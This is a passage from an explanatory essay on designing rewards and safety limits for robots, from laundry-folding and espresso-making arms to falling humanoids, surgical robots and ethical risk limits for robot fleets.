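Robots that handle laundry and parcels come closest to pure throughput. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model to fold clothes, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes with two robot arms. The work comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a successful run,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of an unsuccessful run,}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

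where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant and people judge whether each run succeeded. The robot therefore learns to finish quickly and to avoid unsuccessful runs, nearly all of which are misses, such as a shirt folded with its collar facing down.

The robot practises the real task, and in some runs a person takes over to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The algorithm uses these predictions to label each action "good" if it helped by more than a set amount and "bad" otherwise, then trains the policy on all the actions with their labels. During deployment, the policy receives the "good" label and produces the actions that go with it. The second network estimates a whole distribution of returns, divided into 201 levels, so Amin and colleagues could have used a measure such as CVaR. They use only the average, which is reasonable when the worst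 result is minor, such as a crumpled shirt.

Practice on the robot more than doubled successful runs per hour for espresso and for button-up shirts, the laundry item used as a hard test, and roughly halved the share of unsuccessful runs. With T-shirts and shorts, a first round of 300 practice runs raised the success rate above 90%, and a second round mainly made the robot faster. Throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds, and measuring only the success rate would have missed much of that gain. Most of the unsuccessful attempts at box assembly ran out of time.

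The espresso task shows when this objective would become unsuitable. A run counts as unsuccessful if it takes more than 200 seconds or if the robot spills the coffee, and both failures carry the same penalty. That does no harm in a test kitchen, but in a café the robot could spill hot coffee on a customer's hand, and the designer would need a separate penalty for that.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model, without further training for each task, has since matched these specialists' success rates and matched or exceeded their throughput. The model learned from good and bad runs labeled for speed and quality, so operators can make part of the choice between speed and quality after training, by asking for a fast or careful run in the prompt.

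Physical Intelligence (2026) has also published self-reported results from two companies that use its models commercially. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff taking over when the robot got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Remote help works here because a badly packed parcel can wait for someone to fix it. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reports half as many interventions after its own data went into the model's early training.

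### Learning to fall

Legged robots fall often enough that it is worth teaching them how to fall. A person who trips may sacrifice an arm to protect the head, and the arm heals. But *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a commercial robot with one broken part, even a wrist, has to stop work and wait for repair. The owner pays for the repair and knows what the parts cost, so a penalty for damage is a natural choice.

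Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, set such penalties part by part for the Unitree G1 humanoid. If $f_i$ is the contact force on part $i$ beyond that part's own weight, the penalty for contact is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i f_i + 0.3\,\max_i\, w_i f_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of parts that touch something. The weight $w_i$ is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. The robot therefore learns to land on its sturdy parts and to spread the impact. Further penalties cover the loads on its joints and motors.

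A small network detects when the robot can no longer prevent a fall and switches control to the falling policy. Training episodes for that policy last only 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 50 decisions a second, so the penalty comes soon after the actions that cause it.

In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the falling policy reduced peak contact force by 68.3% compared with letting the robot keep trying to walk. A more useful baseline is *damping*, a common emergency mode in which the joints only resist movement. Compared with damping, the policy reduced the force by 59% and cut the share of falls in which a protected part hit something from 56% to 0.7%. On the real robot, it reduced peak impulse by 22.1% compared with damping, which is less than the reductions in force but similar to the 18% reduction in impulse in simulation. The policy works only on flat or nearly flat ground, although stairs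 and ledges often cause the worst damage.

False alarms matter too, because each one turns a normal step into a fall. The network misjudges 0.06% of stable moments. At 50 checks a second, that would be a false alarm about every 30 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. The errors probably cluster in difficult moments, since the test data came from deliberately disturbed robots, and gentle pushes on the real robot triggered no false alarms.

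A policy that controls how a robot falls also needs electricity, so it can't help if the robot loses power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes soft protectors on the robot's body, and its tests include a power loss in the middle of a dance.

None of these penalties protects a bystander. The reward in *SafeFall* has no term for a person underneath the robot, and the person's soft body would lower the contact forces that the reward penalises. This reward suits a robot that works alone, but a robot in a crowded room needs a separate limit to protect people.

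### Arms beside people

An arm that shares a bench with a worker can often prevent contact by slowing down or moving aside. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to do this for a commercial six-joint arm. They chose a CMDP over CVaR because it was simpler to implement and close to PPO, which engineers already use widely. CVaR would have required learning a distribution of returns and tuning the level of risk.

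The policy receives a cost of 1 at any step in which the arm's body collides, its hand moves faster than 0.5 metres per second or a joint exceeds 80% of its top speed. In a stricter mode, the tool must not touch anything either. A light touch and a hard blow count the same, although the blow would harm a worker far more. The speed limits partly compensate by reducing the force of any collision. A CVaR limit on impact force would represent the harm more directly, but Lee and colleagues left CVaR for future work, so nobody knows whether it would have made this arm safer.

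In simulation, an obstacle moved towards the middle of the arm's path. The learned system had only a partial camera view. For comparison, a classical method that pushes the arm away from obstacles received the exact position and shape:

| Speed of the obstacle | Collisions: learned system | Collisions: classical method with exact position |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 m/s | 6% | 2% |
| 0.4 m/s | 36% | 18% |

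Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so the gap between 6% and 2% is two collisions. The results at 0.4 metres per second are more worrying, because people walk about three times as fast. Even with perfect knowledge of the obstacle, the robot collided in 18% of trials, which suggests that better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

Lee and colleagues also ran 20,000 simulated ten-second tasks in both modes. In the stricter mode, the arm's body collided in 0.42% of tasks, or about 1.5 times per hour of operation. Random obstacles make the simulation harder than most workbenches, but even the lowest performance level for industrial safety functions allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. A training constraint can make collisions rarer, but the worker's safety still has to depend on something else, such as a scanner or a hard limit on the arm's force.

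Force limits can also miss harm that occurs after the first contact. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* summarises crash tests with service robots and personal mobility devices that predicted severe head injuries when a person falls to the ground after the initial impact. A mobile robot that gently pushes someone near a kerb may therefore do more harm than its contact force suggests.

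### Surgery

A surgical patient bears the risk of an operation but also receives its benefit, and can agree to it beforehand, so the expected outcome for that patient is a reasonable objective. A limit strict enough to rule out every complication would also rule out the operation. Some steps can be undone, such as gripping tissue in the wrong place, but others cannot, such as cutting through the wrong duct.

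The robot in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) clipped and cut the duct and artery of the gallbladder, a central part of removing the organ. One network chooses the next step and states it in words, and another turns the words into movements. Both learned by imitating human demonstrations, so nobody had to choose a reward. The robot completed the work on all eight test gallbladders without human intervention. These came from pigs and were outside the body, so they neither bled nor moved with breathing. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%.

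Because the robot follows instructions in words, a supervising surgeon can correct it by naming a different step. In a living patient, the surgeon could also approve each irreversible step before the robot takes it. Suppose the robot picks the wrong place to cut once in 50 times and the surgeon overlooks one such error in 20. The robot would then make a wrong cut once in 1,000 times, though it would have to pause briefly before each cut. The rate would be higher if unusual anatomy misled both the robot and the surgeon, or if the surgeon checked less carefully after approving hundreds of correct cuts. Watching the robot and taking over only when something looks wrong would protect the patient less, because scissors can close before a person reacts.

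### Humanoids near people

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safer, but it makes a two-legged robot fall, because the robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. "It can fall over and crush you," a safety engineer told the Wall Street Journal in a 2026 article republished by Mint. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second.

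In the same article, manufacturers say they know of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. Smaller incidents include a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos. Falls onto people were the largest group, with 18 events, and another six events involved stopping or restarting the robot. These numbers depend on what people film and publish, so they are not injury rates.

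An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is studying what happens when a humanoid loses stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. Meanwhile, manufacturers are devising their own protections. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids at one car-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage. According to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), the company's new model, Digit 5, is designed to move away, stop or sit down when it detects a person nearby. Neura Robotics says its humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. Other companies avoid the problem by putting the robot on wheels.

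Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, treat an emergency stop as a choice between coming to rest upright and falling in a controlled way. They extend step-by-step safety to include a goal, because the robot has to reach a standstill before it falls. They use a danger score, for which low values are good:

$$V(s_t) = \max\big\{g(s_t),\ \min\{l(s_t),\ V(s_{t+1})\}\big\}.$$

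Here $g$ is positive when the robot is too low or tilts too far, and $l$ is positive while it is still moving. The score is zero or below only if the robot comes to rest without tilting too far on the way.

A second network estimates the probability that the robot can stop upright. The robot continues its stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last few control steps. Otherwise it switches to damping and falls. In simulation, Long and colleagues started a G1 from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recorded human movement. The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of these runs, but its success rate began to drop at speeds between 2 and 3 metres per second.

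The combined check wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same runs, the check approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have fallen unnecessarily in the other third. Long and colleagues accept unnecessary falls because they consider a failed stop more dangerous. That is plausible when nobody is near, but next to a person, either kind of fall could cause an injury.

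A distance rule is simpler. A robot 1.7 metres tall that stays 2 metres away from people unless it is seated cannot topple onto them from a standing position. But the rule also prevents it from handing anyone a tool while standing, which is the kind of work companies want humanoids to do alongside people. Digit 5's seated position may be a useful compromise, because a seated robot has less far to fall.

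### Ten thousand robots

A failure that is rare for one robot can be routine for an operator with many robots. Suppose each robot causes one failure per million hours and works 4,000 hours a year. A single robot would go 250 years between failures on average, but an operator with 10,000 of them should expect 40 failures a year, or about one every nine days.

A large fleet also makes risk measures less informative. For one robot, CVaR at 5% of the yearly number of failures is 0.08, which is 20 times the average of 0.004. For the whole fleet, if failures are independent, it is about 53, only a third above the average of 40. A risk-averse operator therefore has little reason to choose a different policy from one who looks only at the average. But failures are not always independent, because robots that run the same software can fail for the same reason. An update that made failures ten times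 as likely would lead to about eight in its first week, compared with the usual average of fewer than one.

Now suppose that every failure injures one person. Thirty of the 40 injuries happen among a million pedestrians, who each face a risk of 0.003% a year. The other ten happen among 1,000 warehouse workers, who each face a risk of 1% a year. The operator can either cut pedestrian injuries from 30 to 15 or cut worker injuries from ten to one, but not both.

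On one view, the operator should minimise expected harm by protecting the pedestrians, because that prevents 15 injuries a year instead of nine, and a broken leg is as bad for a pedestrian as for a worker.

The other view is that each exposed person is owed a limit on their risk. If that limit is 0.1% a year, the workers' 1% risk is ten times too high, and the operator has to help them first. At 1% a year, about one worker in four would be injured over a 30-year career, and spending the money to prevent more injuries elsewhere would not help them. The two views disagree about whether a benefit to some people can make up for a high risk to others.

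Each view has an awkward consequence. An operator who minimises expected harm may leave the same 1,000 people at high risk as long as injuries can be prevented more cheaply elsewhere. An operator who only has to meet a limit on each worker's risk could rotate 10,000 workers through the same jobs. Each worker would face a risk of 0.1%, but ten people would still be injured every year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the two ideas in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally intolerable. Below those limits, it expects employers to keep reducing risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This seems better than either view alone, because the limits protect the most exposed people and the duty to keep reducing risk gives the operator a reason to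 lower the total risk.

Designers still have to convert a limit on each person's risk into a limit for each robot before they can use it in training. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% risk of injury per worker per year, and a worker spends 2,000 hours a year near robots. Together, the robots near that worker may then cause at most one injury in two million hours. If ten robots are always nearby, each may injure that worker at most once in 20 million hours. The permitted risk per robot therefore depends on how many robots are near each worker, so a policy that meets the limit in one warehouse may break it in another.

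### Output inside a safety limit

These cases combine objectives in much the same way. The robot must stay within the limits set to protect people. Subject to those limits, it maximises throughput minus penalties for damage that its owner can price, so extra output can never justify breaking a limit.

The designer should measure how much the limit reduces throughput. If the delivery robot may not risk destruction at all, its average falls from 89.1 to 80 points per trip, a loss of 10%. But the safe route takes twice as long, so an operator who would otherwise immediately replace lost robots gets 55% fewer points per hour.

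Researchers have measured the loss on only a few systems. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm reached its target 82.5% of the time when its tool was allowed to touch things and 67.3% when it was not. The arm's body collided about half as often in the stricter mode. The comparison is imperfect because that mode also varied the tool's size, and a bulky tool may put some targets out of reach. On flat ground, Zeng and Dixit's most cautious walking robot earned 22% less reward per second than the ordinary one, although neither failed there. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' real drone lost nothing by training with a safety filter instead of a penalty.

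These systems are too different to compare strictly, but they suggest that caution reduces performance most when it applies everywhere. The cautious walking policy moved slowly even on easy ground, whereas a filter changes the robot's actions only near a limit. The falling policy of Meng and colleagues likewise doesn't affect normal operation, except during false alarms.

Better hardware can recover some of the lost output without relaxing the limit. With brakes twice as strong, the delivery robot can drive 41% faster and still stop in the same distance. If its sensors detect pedestrians from twice as far away, it can start braking earlier and drive faster where it previously had to slow down.
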